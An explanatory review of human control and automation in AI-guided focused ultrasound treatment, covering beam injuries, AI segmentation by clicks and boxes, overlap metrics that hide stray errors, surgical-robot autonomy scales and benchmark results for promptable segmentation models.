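# Human control and automation in AI-guided focused ultrasound and other image-guided treatments

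## How image-guided treatment works and where a person can step in

In image-guided treatment, doctors use scans to aim at a target inside the body that they cannot see directly. The most familiar form is radiotherapy, which aims radiation at tumours. Focused ultrasound, a newer form, concentrates sound waves on a small spot, usually to destroy tissue with heat, and needs no incision. According to the Focused Ultrasound Foundation's *2025 State of the Field* (2025), doctors treated nearly 151,000 patients with it in 2024, on about 1,700 machines, and regulators have authorised devices for 38 diseases.

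Every such treatment depends on an outline of the target. Radiologists call the task of marking which points of the scan belong to the target segmentation. It produces a mask, and the edge of the mask is called a contour. Doctors used to draw the contour by hand, and many still do, but artificial intelligence (AI) software can now draw it for them. In some systems the software also proposes the dose or steers the energy. Hamilton's *The Role of AI in Focused Ultrasound* describes a review of more than 130 papers in which gynaecology accounted for about a fifth of the uses, including segmentation for aiming before and during treatment. How much of the work a doctor should keep depends partly on how good the software is and partly on what the beam does to the patient when the outline is wrong.

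### How the beam destroys tissue

Focused ultrasound concentrates sound much as a magnifying glass concentrates sunlight. Many beams, each too weak to harm the tissue it passes through, meet at one point and heat it within seconds. One second above 60 °C is enough to kill tissue, as Antoniou, Georgiou and colleagues note in *Full coverage path planning algorithm for MRgFUS therapy* (2022).

Focused ultrasound treats a small spot at a time. In *Ultrasound-guided high-intensity focused ultrasound for symptomatic uterine fibroids*, Dohmen, Recker and colleagues (2024) treated 100 women with a focus 1–3 mm wide and 8–15 mm long. A uterine fibroid, a benign growth in the wall of the womb, is often several centimetres across, so the team has to fill it with spots side by side, using bursts of energy called sonications. Some machines spread the focus to cover more tissue per sonication, about 1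 cubic centimetre in the trials behind *MR-guided focused ultrasound (MRgFUS) is effective*. At that rate, a round fibroid 6 cm across, with a volume of 113 cubic centimetres, would need about 113 sonications. With 20 seconds for each sonication and 90 seconds of cooling, filling it completely would take about three and a half hours.

The cooling is needed because heat spreads. Antoniou and colleagues explain that if the machine works along the target row by row, warmth from the early spots leaks into the later ones, so the early spots get too little heat and the later ones too much. The tissue in front of the focus also warms with every burst. Damage can therefore extend beyond the contour that sets where the energy goes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s 2004 safety summary for one device, hosted by Innolitics, describes fifteen women who had part of a fibroid treated before a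 planned hysterectomy, so that pathologists could examine the tissue afterwards. In one woman, doctors had prescribed a treatment volume of 6.9 cubic centimetres, but the affected volume was 38 cubic centimetres.

Doctors guide the beam with MRI or with ordinary diagnostic ultrasound. MRI gives detailed pictures and a temperature map, because the signal from tissue shifts slightly as the tissue warms. The map is imprecise. In the tests on rabbit muscle that the 2004 FDA summary treats as most definitive, the error was about 20%, or about 6 °C on a rise of 30 °C, and the manufacturer had not calibrated the method on human fibroids. Ultrasound shows the target in real time, but the operator judges the effect by eye, from a change in grey tone. Dohmen and colleagues moved to the next spot when they saw that change, or after at least 50 seconds of sonication.

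### What a stray beam injures

The bowel can slip between the abdominal wall and the womb, into the path of the ultrasound beam. Gas and hard particles inside it reflect or absorb the sound, which can burn and perforate the bowel. *Magnetic resonance-guided focused ultrasound surgery (MRgFUS) treatment for uterine fibroids* (Abdullah, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2010) describes this as rare but possible.

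Focused ultrasound can injure nerves indirectly by heating nearby bone. Bone absorbs ultrasound more readily than soft tissue does, so even a weakened beam beyond the target can heat the sacrum, the bone at the base of the spine, and the nerves beside it. Two of the 100 women whom Dohmen and colleagues treated had temporary irritation of the sciatic nerve. *Sacral injury and influencing factors after ultrasonic ablation of uterine fibroids* links damage to the sacrum itself with fibroids 10 mm or less from the bone and with high total energy.

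Skin burns occur where hair, scars or air bubbles trap energy at the surface. In the American approval trial, 5 of the 109 women had a skin burn. In prostate treatment, the organ at risk is the rectum, which lies directly behind the gland. A burn there can open a fistula, an abnormal channel between the rectum and the urinary tract. *Management of acquired prostatic fistulas in adults* reports a fistula rate below 3% after a single session and above 5% in patients who have repeat treatment or treatment after another therapy has failed.

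### One fibroid treatment, from scan to check

Abdullah and colleagues describe a complete treatment at their hospital in Kuala Lumpur using the ExAblate 2000, an MRI-guided machine that the FDA approved for fibroids in October 2004. Their author list includes the manufacturer, Insightec. The division of labour between physician and machine has changed little since. In the fifteen-step protocol that Peregrino, Messina and colleagues published in *Magnetic resonance-guided focused ultrasound for uterine fibroids* (2025), a physician still outlines the target by hand.

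**Scan.** A person first decides whether to treat. The radiologist looks for a clear path to the fibroid, with no bowel in the way, and checks that most of the fibroid lies within 12 cm of the skin. During treatment, the woman lies face down over a water bath that holds the ultrasound source. She is sedated but awake enough to talk. If bowel blocks the beam or the fibroid lies too near the sacrum, staff can fill the bladder or rectum to move the womb.

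On new MRI scans, the physician marks what the beam must spare (bowel, pubic bone, spine and sacrum) and then draws the region to treat. This region stays at least 1 cm inside the outer surface of the womb, and the sonications stay at least 4 cm from bone. These margins are conventions and vary. The 2004 FDA summary lists a margin of 1.5 cm to the surface of the womb, while the physicians in *Prediction of non-perfusion volume ratio for uterine fibroids* kept the focus 1 cm inside the edge of the fibroid.

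**Dose.** The operator chooses how densely to pack the spots and how long to make them. The software then fills the region with these spots, which are cylinders 5 mm wide and 25–45 mm long, and colours each one. The operator can fire at a green spot. A yellow spot means that the energy reaching the sacrum has passed a lower safety limit; the operator may still fire, but should change the settings and ask the patient about pain in her back or legs. At a red spot, the software blocks firing until someone angles the beam, moves the spot or changes the settings. This check uses only what the physician has marked, so it will not protect a loop of bowel that the physician missed.

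**Delivery.** The operator first delivers one or more low-energy test bursts, compares the warm spot on the temperature map with the planned one, and corrects the aim. Treatment bursts last 20–30 seconds each, and after each one the operator can change the energy, duration, frequency or spot size. Abdullah and colleagues call this arrangement "closed-loop", although a physician makes the adjustments. Engineers use the term for systems in which the machine measures the effect of its action and adjusts the next action without waiting for a person.

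In *Magnetic Resonance Imaging-Guided Focused Ultrasound Surgery*, the patient holds a button that can stop a burst, and the physician has another at the workstation. The ExAblate also cuts the energy by itself if it detects unintended motion. The patient's button matters because she may feel a heated nerve before anyone sees it on a screen. The American trial admitted only women who could report sensations during treatment.

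At the end, the team checks the result by injecting a contrast agent, which travels with the blood. Dead tissue stays dark on the scan, and its share of the fibroid is called the non-perfused volume ratio. Abdullah and colleagues put the ratio needed for a good result at 60–70%, while *Achieving NPVR ≥ 80% as technical success of high-intensity focused ultrasound ablation* uses a threshold of 80%. The Kuala Lumpur team will not heat tissue that contains the agent, so it cannot correct anything that day after the contrast scan. Dohmen and colleagues, who used an ultrasound contrast agent, could check towards the end of the session and continue treatment if less than half of the fibroid had lost its blood supply.

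### Who draws the outline

Drawing by hand is slow. Antoniou and colleagues cite an average of 18 minutes for outlining the target in MRI-guided treatments of the womb, and the team may have to redraw it if the patient moves. AI software offers three other ways of working:

- **Autonomous mode:** the software finds and outlines the target with no human input.
- **Click mode:** a person marks one or a few points inside or outside the target, and the software outlines it.
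- **Box mode:** a person draws a rectangle around the target (a bounding box), and the software outlines what lies in it.

The click or box is a prompt that identifies which object in the image is the target. A box also shows roughly how far the target extends. Without a prompt, software has to identify the target on its own and can trace a neat contour around the wrong object.

In the planner that Antoniou and colleagues built, the user draws the contour by placing at least three points on the image. The software joins the points into a polygon, fills it with spots and sorts the spots into a zigzag path. This is not click mode, because the software does not use the image to find the edge of the lesion.

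Once the AI has finished a contour, a person can edit it with a brush or further clicks. A click counts as a prompt if it comes before the first contour and as an edit if it changes a finished one. The person can also approve the contour unchanged, or only watch the treatment, ready to press the stop button. Formal levels of autonomy rank these arrangements by how much the machine decides and does itself. Approval takes the least effort and carries the greatest risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong output or correct it too little.

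### How to score an outline, and what the score hides

Researchers judge an AI outline by comparing it with a reference outline, usually drawn by an expert. *ESR Essentials*, a guide for radiologists (Chupetlovska, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2025), divides the common measures into measures of overlap and measures of distance between edges.

The Dice score is twice the volume that the two masks share, divided by the sum of their volumes. It runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). Intersection over union (IoU), a stricter score, is the shared volume divided by the total volume that either mask covers. Both scores always rank outlines in the same order, because IoU equals Dice divided by (2 − Dice). Boundary distance is the gap between the two contours in millimetres, reported as a mean or as a Hausdorff distance. The strict Hausdorff distance is the largest gap anywhere, but many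 studies report the 95th percentile so that a few outlying points do not determine the result.

Suppose software draws three faulty outlines of a spherical fibroid with a 30 mm radius. The first is 2 mm too small all round, and the second is 2 mm too large. The third matches the fibroid exactly but also includes a stray blob beside the bowel, 10 mm wide and centred 20 mm outside the fibroid.

| Outline | Dice | IoU | Mean boundary distance | Largest boundary distance |
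|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mm too small all round | 0.90 | 0.81 | 2 mm | 2 mm |
| 2 mm too large all round | 0.90 | 0.82 | 2 mm | 2 mm |
| Correct, plus a stray blob | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.3 mm | 25 mm |

The outline with the blob has a nearly perfect Dice score, far better than the other two, but it may be the only one that would lead to a hole in the bowel if used for treatment. The blob adds less than half a percent to the volume, so it barely changes overlap scores, and averaging dilutes its effect on the mean distance. Even the 95th-percentile distance is zero, because the blob makes up less than 3% of the mask's surface, and only the largest distance reveals the error.

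Whether the blob causes harm depends on how the planner uses the mask. A planner that trims 10 mm from every mask as a safety margin would erase the blob, but one that fills the whole mask with spots would aim at the bowel. Chupetlovska and colleagues sensibly suggest deleting small disconnected pieces automatically, though a size limit set too high could also delete a small second fibroid. A person who looks at the whole mask could remove the blob with one stroke.

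The Dice score also depends on lesion size. The same 2 mm shortfall on a fibroid with a 10 mm radius scores 0.68, so a low score on a small lesion can reflect the same edge error as a high score on a large one. The reference outline is also uncertain. Chupetlovska and colleagues show one liver tumour that measured 6.7 cubic centimetres in one phase of a contrast scan and 3.0 in another. Even if the smaller outline lay wholly inside the larger, the Dice score between them would be only 0.62, with no AI involved.

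Overlap scores are also nearly the same whether an outline is too small or too large. The outlines that are 2 mm too small and 2 mm too large both score 0.90, but the small one leaves 21 cubic centimetres of fibroid untreated, almost a fifth of the whole, and the large one includes 24 cubic centimetres of healthy tissue. Leaving some of a fibroid untreated is usually less harmful than injuring healthy tissue, because the growth is benign and Abdullah and colleagues will repeat an incomplete treatment as soon as a week later. With a cancer, the untreated rim may kill the patient, so a doctor may reasonably accept some injury to healthy tissue to avoid leaving it.

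## Scales that rank how much a machine does by itself

Engineers and regulators usually rate how much a machine does by itself with a single number, the level of autonomy. The number is convenient, but experts rate the same machine differently, and a single rating for the whole treatment gives little indication of which steps were automated. For example, software may outline the treatment area while the clinician fires every burst by hand, or the clinician may draw the outline and let the machine fire.

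### The six levels

Most later work uses the scale that Yang, Cambias and colleagues proposed in the two-page editorial *Medical robotics* (2017). Carmakers already had defined levels for self-driving vehicles, but medical robots had none, so the group offered six levels as "one possible framework". The review *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* calls this scale the field's primary reference point for research and regulation.

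Yang and colleagues mostly describe types of machine, so the named devices below come from two later reviews. Those for levels 0 and 1 are from *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, by Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues, and those for levels 2 and 3 are from *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, by Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024).

| Level | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | The machine follows the user's commands | Da Vinci, a remote-controlled robot for keyhole surgery |
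| 1: robot assistance | The surgeon controls the tool continuously; the machine guides or restrains it | Mako, for joint replacement |
| 2: task autonomy | The surgeon starts a task; the machine carries it out | CorPath GRX, which makes some automatic movements while steering instruments through blood vessels |
| 3: conditional autonomy | The machine devises a plan; a person chooses or approves it | TSolution One, which plans and mills bone for new joints |
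| 4: high autonomy | The machine makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | None cleared in the United States by the end of 2023 |
| 5: full autonomy | The machine performs the whole operation with no human | None |

Control changes from continuous at level 1 to discrete at level 2. At level 1 the surgeon moves the tool throughout. At level 2 the surgeon indicates, for example, where a row of stitches should go, then watches the machine and intervenes if necessary. At level 3 the machine also works out how to do the task. Yang and colleagues compare a level 4 machine to a trainee surgeon who operates while a senior colleague supervises. In 2017 they thought some devices had already reached level 3, and they considered level 5 science fiction.

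### Four functions instead of one number

The International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes safety standards for electrical equipment, took a finer approach in its technical report IEC/TR 60601-4-1 (IEC, 2017). *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) explains that the report describes autonomy through four functions, each of which a person or a machine can perform: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring it. In focused ultrasound, these correspond to proposing an energy for the next spot, settling on it, firing the burst and reading the temperature.

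The report covers all medical electrical equipment, whether or not it is called a robot. Its worked examples include a machine that reshapes bone, an automated defibrillator and image-guided radiotherapy, which is the most similar of the three to focused ultrasound. The report therefore applies to focused ultrasound delivered through the skin, which the separate IEC safety standard for surgical robots excludes. Chinzei (2019), in *Safety of Surgical Robots and IEC 80601-2-77*, explains that the standard covers only invasive instruments, and that a machine that sends only energy through the skin does not count as invasive. The same ultrasound source would fall under the standard if a robot carried it into the body on an endoscope.

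Chinzei, who led the working group on that standard, identifies two limits of the 2017 report. It contains three methods for classifying a device's degree of autonomy (descriptive, binary and weighted) but no way to convert results between them. It also does not tie autonomy to risk, and a more autonomous device is not necessarily more dangerous than a less autonomous one. A machine can react faster than a person, which IEC lists among the reasons for adding autonomy. But an operator who has little to do can lose track of what the machine is doing, and Chinzei notes that this has led to fatal accidents in aviation.

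An older scheme comes from human-factors research. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed it in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* to give an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage has its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic. In focused ultrasound, the scan acquires information, drawing the outline is part of the analysis, setting the dose is choosing an action and delivering the burst is carrying it out. A hospital could therefore automate the analysis almost completely and leave the action to a physician, an arrangement the six-level scale cannot describe.

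### What US regulators have cleared

Lee and colleagues used a version of the six-level scale to rate every surgical robot that the FDA cleared from 2015 to 2023, including older robots that received new clearances in that period. They screened 37,981 database records and found 49 robots.

| Level | Robots | With clinical test data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 13 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 and 5 | 0 | 0 |
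| **Total** | **49** | **19** |

Of the three robots at level 3, one mills bone, one takes prostate biopsies and one harvests hair follicles. All three had clinical data, but the count covers only whether a robot had such data, not how well it performed. Most of the 49 robots reached the market by showing that they were substantially equivalent to an earlier device.

Most of the autonomy in the sample comes from conventional closed-loop control, and very little comes from AI. Lee and colleagues found machine learning in the FDA submissions of only two robots, where it helped with tasks such as moving the camera and taking measurements. Manufacturers advertised it for three more robots but did not mention it in their FDA summaries. A bone-milling robot can therefore rank high on the scale without any machine learning, while a machine that uses a state-of-the-art AI outline may rank low.

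The count stops in December 2023, but later reviews still rely on it, including *At the cutting edge*, by Khanna, Raison and colleagues (2025), and *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*. Lee and colleagues also excluded robotic focused ultrasound and robotic radiotherapy from the count because neither needs an incision.

### Why the same kind of machine gets different levels

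Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, argue that surgery accepted highly autonomous machines long ago without calling them autonomous. They put laser eye surgery at level 4 because, once the surgeon has set the parameters and docked the eye, the lasers cut and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence. They also rate bone milling at level 4, and they regard radiosurgery, which delivers a planned dose of radiation to a target in the brain, as another example of this pattern. Lee and colleagues, however, put the TSolution One, a bone-milling robot, at level 3.

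Both groups agree that a surgeon approves a bone-milling robot's plan, then watches while the robot cuts. Their ratings differ because Gumbs and colleagues consider only who alters the tissue, which is one of four functions (executing), while Lee and colleagues consider all four. For level 4, Lee and colleagues require a machine that selects the best plan itself, updates it during surgery and can finish the operation without the surgeon intervening. A robot whose plan the surgeon selects or revises stays at level 3, however much of the cutting it does.

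Lee's definition is more useful for focused ultrasound. A physician can't heat tissue deep inside the body by hand, so the machine always carries out the step that alters the tissue. Ranking by that step alone would put nearly every focused ultrasound treatment at level 4, including one in which a physician chooses and fires each burst.

In dentistry, *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* assigns level 2 to robots that cut the jawbone for an implant according to a plan made beforehand. Cutting bone to a plan under supervision can therefore be rated 2, 3 or 4. The difference between 2 and 3 may reflect a real difference between machines, since the TSolution One's software designs the plan from the patient's anatomy, and a robot that only follows a preset plan does less.

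Even raters who use the same version of the scale can disagree. The AquaBeam removes prostate tissue with a jet of water, guided by ultrasound and a camera. Lee and colleagues rate it at level 2. Khanna and colleagues adopt Lee's scale and repeat Lee's totals, but give the AquaBeam as their example of level 3, stressing that the robot performs the resection without the surgeon's direct control. They also report that the surgeon must define the contours, angle and depth, and under Lee's definition a machine that needs this input from a person is at level 2.

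Reviews also disagree about the lowest levels. Yang and colleagues put remote-controlled robots at level 0, but Lee and colleagues reserve that level for tools with no robotic parts and put the same robots at level 1. Some of the 42 robots at level 1 in Lee's review would therefore be level 0 on the original scale. Attanasio and colleagues describe all commercial platforms as having no autonomy, although their own chart of research progress lists the AquaBeam's treatment of the prostate as a solved commercial problem.

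The scales are worded differently for cases where a clinician only approves an AI plan. Yang and colleagues include a machine that selects the best plan for a doctor to approve in level 3. In Lee's version, a machine that selects the best plan itself and carries it out after approval meets part of the definition of level 4. The boundary can also depend on the doctor's habits, although the machine's official level stays the same whether a doctor revises most plans or approves them all.

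Levels on other scales need even more care to interpret. *Preliminary Evaluation of an Ultrasound-Guided Robotic System for Autonomous Percutaneous Intervention* (Mohan, Agrawal and Patel, 2024) uses a scale on which levels 5 to 9 all count as "assisted autonomy". It reports level 7 as the highest for an ultrasound therapy system, but its example is a pair of robots that place needles under ultrasound guidance, not a focused ultrasound system. Level 7 on this scale also does not mean that the system has gone beyond level 5 on Yang's scale.

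Nagy and Haidegger give the surroundings and the task each a difficulty score from 1 to 5, separate from the level of autonomy. A rigid, stationary bone specimen on a bench scores 3 for surroundings, while living soft tissue that moves with the body scores 5. A fibroid in a breathing patient is therefore a harder target than a clamped bone, even if the machines treating them have the same level of autonomy.

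### Outlining is one step of the treatment

An interaction mode, such as autonomous, click or box mode, describes how a person and the software produce the outline, whereas a level of autonomy describes the whole treatment. The two are easy to confuse because some scales rate software tools on their own. For instance, *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) puts segmentation tools that work from prompts at the lowest of three levels for medical AI, at which a clinician must confirm every decision. That rating is fair for the tool, but it does not cover whether a physician or a computer will control the beam afterwards.

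Several recent papers recommend describing each function separately. *The robotic PIANO*, a review of human factors in robotic surgery, argues that any description of autonomy must state both the function and the level. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* warns that a single label can hide important differences. The table below covers the MRI-guided fibroid treatment that Abdullah and colleagues described in Kuala Lumpur, with a column for each of the IEC's four functions.

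| Step | Generates options | Selects | Executes | Monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | Physician | Physician | Physician draws it on the scan | Physician, who may redraw it if the patient moves |
| Dose | Operator sets the spacing and length of the spots; software lays them out | Operator, though software blocks unsafe spots | Software applies the settings | Software checks the energy reaching marked structures |
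| Delivery | Physician proposes corrections after each burst | Physician | Machine fires the burst | Machine maps the temperature; physician interprets it |
| Stopping | Patient, physician or the machine's motion check | Whichever reacts first | Machine cuts the energy | All three |

No single number fits all four rows. The outline is entirely manual, while the motion check can make stopping entirely automatic. Automatic stopping is probably the least controversial automation in the treatment, since a needless stop wastes a little time and a late one can burn healthy tissue. Level 2 best fits the treatment as a whole, because the physician decides on each burst and the machine carries it out.

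Suppose the hospital now adopts autonomous mode for the outline. The AI software finds the fibroid and outlines it without human input, and the physician approves the outline. Only the top row of the table changes. The physician still fires every burst and checks the temperature map after each one, so the treatment remains at level 2. If the outline includes a stray blob beside the bowel, the physician can catch the error when approving the outline or before firing at the spots inside the blob. The software's colour warnings will not help if nobody has marked the bowel.

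In the opposite arrangement, the physician draws the fibroid by hand and presses start. The machine chooses the order of the spots, fires, measures the temperature, adjusts the energy and moves on. The top row stays manual, while the dose and delivery rows pass almost entirely to the machine. The AquaBeam already divides the work in much this way, with the surgeon drawing the contour and the robot cutting. If the physician mistakenly includes a loop of bowel in the contour, the machine will treat it as part of the target, and the main human safeguard left is the stop button.

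By Lee's definitions, both arrangements could count as level 2, because a physician fires each burst in the first and supplies the contour in the second. Yet an error in the contour is much more likely to reach the patient in the second. Level 2 covers an even wider range because Lee and colleagues rate each robot by its most autonomous function. It includes both the AquaBeam and the Senhance, a robot for keyhole surgery whose automatic function is to move the camera. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that risk depends on the procedure. The risk from a faulty contour depends mainly on how many times a person looks at the target after the contour is drawn and before the tissue is heated.

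## Benchmarks of clicks and boxes on medical images

Drawing a contour by hand can take a physician many minutes, while a click or a box takes seconds. Whether the faster method is worth using depends on how good the software's outline is. Researchers measure this on benchmarks, which are collections of scans with expert outlines. A box usually gives a better outline than a click, but the model's training images can matter just as much as the choice between them. Most published scores are higher than a clinician could expect in practice, because a program computed the clicks and boxes from the expert outline.

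### How a promptable model works

*Interactive segmentation of medical images through fully convolutional neural networks* (Sakinis, Milletari and colleagues, 2019) describes an early design for a neural network that outlines organs on CT scans from a user's clicks. The software turns the clicks into two extra images, one for clicks inside the organ and one for clicks outside it. Each image is black except for a soft bright spot at each click. The network processes both images together with the scan. The user can correct the outline by clicking on any part of the organ it missed or any area it wrongly included.

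Most newer models derive from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which Meta released in 2023 for everyday photographs. Magg, ter Wee and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting with the human-touch*, describe its three parts:

1. The image encoder converts the scan into a grid of numbers that capture the texture, edges and surroundings at each place. It does not use the prompt, so it needs to run only once per image, however many clicks follow.
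2. The prompt encoder converts the click or box into numbers that the model can combine with the image. A click becomes a position and a label (inside or outside the target), and a box becomes the positions of two opposite corners.
3. The mask decoder combines the two sets of numbers and scores each pixel for how likely it is to belong to the target. The pixels above a threshold form the mask.

After a correcting click, the decoder recomputes the whole mask, so a click at one edge of a tumour can also move the opposite edge, whereas a brush stroke changes only the pixels it covers.

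SAM handles one flat image at a time, so the user has to prompt every slice of a 3D scan. SAM2, SAM's successor for video, can treat the slices as frames of a film. After it outlines a slice, it stores a summary of the image, the prompt and the mask in a memory bank, which drops the oldest entry when full. It then uses this memory to continue the outline on the next slice without a new prompt.

One box on one slice can produce a 3D mask, but an error can also spread from slice to slice. In CT scans of bones, Magg and colleagues saw masks grow across a joint into the neighbouring structure. Results improved when they gave the model the top and bottom slices of the bone as limits.

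### What each prompt leaves open

A click marks a location but doesn't show the size of the target. If a physician clicks the centre of a fibroid, the click could equally mean a dark patch inside the fibroid, the whole fibroid or the whole womb. A second click on healthy womb, labelled "outside", rules out the whole womb. *RadioActive* (2024), a benchmark of 3D scans, links the weakness of clicks to the low contrast between diseased tissue and its surroundings. In its tests, models trained on medical images did better than general models with clicks but worse with boxes.

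A box shows where the target is and how big it is, but not which tissue inside the box is the target. Bone has a hard shell around a spongy core, and the two look different on CT. Magg and colleagues found that models sometimes confused one layer with the whole bone, because neither a click nor a box specifies which one the user wants.

Newer models also accept a short phrase, such as the name of an organ. The phrase specifies the kind of target but not its location, so the model still has to search for it, as it does without a prompt.

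### Clicks against boxes on ultrasound

Micro-ultrasound images the prostate at 29 MHz, compared with 6–12 MHz for conventional ultrasound. The images are sharper but full of speckle, a grainy pattern caused by interfering sound waves. Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari (2026), in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Medical Vision Foundation Models*, tested prompts on these images with MedSAM, a version of SAM that other researchers had trained on more than 1.5 million medical images. They did not train it further. The scores below come from 20 patients.

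| Prompt | Dice |
|---|---|
| One click at the centre | 0.018 |
| 25 random clicks inside the prostate | 0.060 |
| Nine clicks in a dense grid | 0.070 |
| Five clicks in a grid | 0.131 |
| One click at the centre and four outside | 0.255 |
| One click and a loose box | 0.350 |
| Automatic box at the average position | 0.691 |
| Automatic box, refined in a second pass | 0.698 |
| Box computed from the expert's outline | 0.865 |

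Abbas and colleagues blame the speckle, which gives a click no stable local contrast, and they advise against clicks in clinical software for this kind of image. That advice goes further than the evidence, because Magg and colleagues list MedSAM in their survey as accepting boxes but not clicks, so the failure may come more from the model than from the image. The table also supports this explanation, since a click with a loose box scored only half as much as an automatic box that was not adapted to the individual patient. The loose box may explain part of that gap, but the click may also have lowered the score.

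A model trained on ultrasound performs much better with clicks. In *Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement*, Qin, Khan and colleagues (2026) gathered 53 public datasets with about 457,000 images. They gave SAM2 a new image encoder, trained the result on 46 of the datasets and named it SonoBase. They used the other seven datasets to compare SonoBase with the original SAM2 and with MedSAM2, a version of SAM2 for medical images. The table gives the mean IoU on those seven datasets, as a percentage.

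| Model | One click | One box | Box and one correcting click |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM2 | 27.7 | 73.1 | 66.6 |
| MedSAM2 | 34.4 | 71.5 | 68.6 |
| SonoBase | 64.5 | 79.8 | At least 80 |

All three models scored higher with a box than with a click. SonoBase more than doubled SAM2's score with a click but added less than 7 points with a box, so a good box apparently makes up for much of a model's weakness.

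Qin and colleagues also tested models on 3D prostate ultrasound scans from eight patients, after training SonoBase on other scans from the same collection. With one click on one slice, SonoBase reached an IoU of 72.2%. All ultrasound images contain speckle, so speckle alone does not make clicks useless, though these were not micro-ultrasound scans. Memory across slices can fail badly, however. From one box on one slice of the same scans, SonoBase reached 75.4%, while SAM2 reached 2.8% and MedSAM2 1.7%.

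### Was the model as good as a person?

The best micro-ultrasound score, 0.865, is similar to the scores that three people without expert training achieved on the same 20 patients. A master's student scored 0.883, a clinician with limited ultrasound experience 0.874 and a medical student 0.833. None of these scores differed significantly from the model's, although a test on 20 patients can easily miss a real difference. The model's scores varied less from patient to patient than those of any of the three people.

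Without extra processing, MedSAM scored 0.749 with the box. Sharpening the contrast, thickening the mask, and then smoothing and slightly enlarging its contour raised the score to 0.865. Abbas and colleagues quote 0.939 for MicroSegNet, a network that other researchers had trained on expert outlines of micro-ultrasound scans, but the two results are not directly comparable.

The comparison with people also gives the model an advantage. A program made the box by finding the smallest box around the expert's outline and adding 20 pixels on every side, although Abbas and colleagues call it a manual prompt. The three people had only the scan, while the model also had the positions of the gland's four outermost edges.

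The box gives the model a large part of the answer. Suppose a prostate appears as a perfect oval, 600 pixels wide and 400 high. A program that ignored the scan and drew an oval touching all four sides of the box would score 0.92. This method would work less well on real prostates, which are less regular, but a high score with such a box is still weak evidence that the model can find the edge of the gland.

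### Finding the target without a person

Abbas and colleagues tried two ways to replace the expert's box. They first placed a box of average size at the average position, both calculated from 55 other patients. They then used the resulting mask to place a tighter box and ran the model again. The two methods scored 0.691 and 0.698, against 0.880 for the expert's box in the same comparison. (The paper gives 0.865 for that box in its main results.) The prostate is fairly easy to locate because the operator aims the probe at it. A tumour can lie almost anywhere in an organ, so average positions would help much less.

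In *Automatic segmentation of colorectal liver metastases for ultrasound-based navigated resection*, Natali, Olthof and colleagues (2025) used a box drawn by a person to help a neural network segment tumours in patients whose bowel cancer had spread to the liver. During the operation, the team sweeps an ultrasound probe over the liver, and software assembles the images into a 3D volume. The user draws a box around the tumour. The software crops the volume to the box and passes it to the network, which returns a mask that the user can adjust. This is a simpler use of a box than SAM's, because the box only removes everything outside it.

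The team compared this method with two others on recorded scans from 20 patients. In the semi-automatic method, the user marks a starting point and the software grows a region from it.

| Method | Median Dice | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic outlining | 0.83 | 243.7 s |
| Box, then network | 0.74 | 54.5 s |
| Network on the whole volume, no box | 0.02 | 65.4 s |

The box saved about three minutes per tumour but somewhat reduced accuracy. Leaving it out saved no time and made the results much worse, mostly because the network missed many tumours completely. When Natali and colleagues excluded those tumours, the median without a box rose to 0.60.

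The researchers then used the box method during five operations, where it was similarly accurate but took slightly longer. They consider the accuracy clinically acceptable, but the median near-worst boundary distance on the 20 recorded scans was about 17 mm, and the median tumour in the five operations was 16 mm across. A surgeon can see and feel the tissue before cutting it, but a machine that heats everything inside the contour would need a much closer fit. The researchers also left out tumours that look nearly the same as the surrounding liver, which are the hardest to outline.

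Software without a prompt can do far better when it has trained on enough scans of the same kind. Qin and colleagues trained a separate network for each of eight ultrasound datasets and ran it with no prompt. These specialist networks averaged an IoU of 76.3%, compared with 74.4% for SonoBase with a click and 78.4% with a box. The specialist networks' worst errors were extra or wrong regions, which a prompt helps prevent.

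An average overlap score can hide such errors, which matter more for treatment than the average does. On images of the fetal head, the specialist network had a slightly higher IoU than SonoBase with a box (95.7% against 94.9%). But its measurements of head circumference were off by 2.83 mm on average, against 1.81 mm for SonoBase, because it segmented a few images very badly.

Naming the target in text is not yet a good substitute for drawing a box around it. SAM3, the successor to SAM2, had a Dice score of 0.138 on ultrasound when Qin and colleagues gave it only the target's name. Training it on their ultrasound collection raised the score to 0.681.

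### When a correction makes the outline worse

Adding a click to correct an outline can make it less accurate at first. On the seven datasets that Qin and colleagues kept for testing, the first correcting click lowered MedSAM2's mean IoU from 71.5% to 68.6% and SAM2's from 73.1% to 66.6%. Both had recovered by the third click, while SonoBase improved steadily.

A program placed every click inside a real error, so poor aim can't explain the drop. Qin and colleagues attribute it to the two older models, which do not combine a box and a click properly without enough training on ultrasound. *Guiding the Guidance* (Marinov, Stiefelhagen and Kleesiek, 2023) found a similar problem when it tested click-based networks on CT scans of the spleen and on PET scans, which show tumours by their uptake of a radioactive tracer. Only about 65% of the simulated clicks raised the Dice score. A clinician who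 corrects an outline by clicking should therefore check the whole mask again, including the parts that were right before.

Corrections also take time. Qin and colleagues treat an IoU of 80% (a Dice of about 0.89) as good enough for clinical use, and assume that a box takes 4 seconds and a click takes 2. On those assumptions, SonoBase reaches the threshold in 6 seconds, with a box and one click. MedSAM2 needs 14 seconds, with a box and five clicks, and SAM2 does not reach it within seven clicks. The threshold slightly favors SonoBase, which started just below it at 79.8%.

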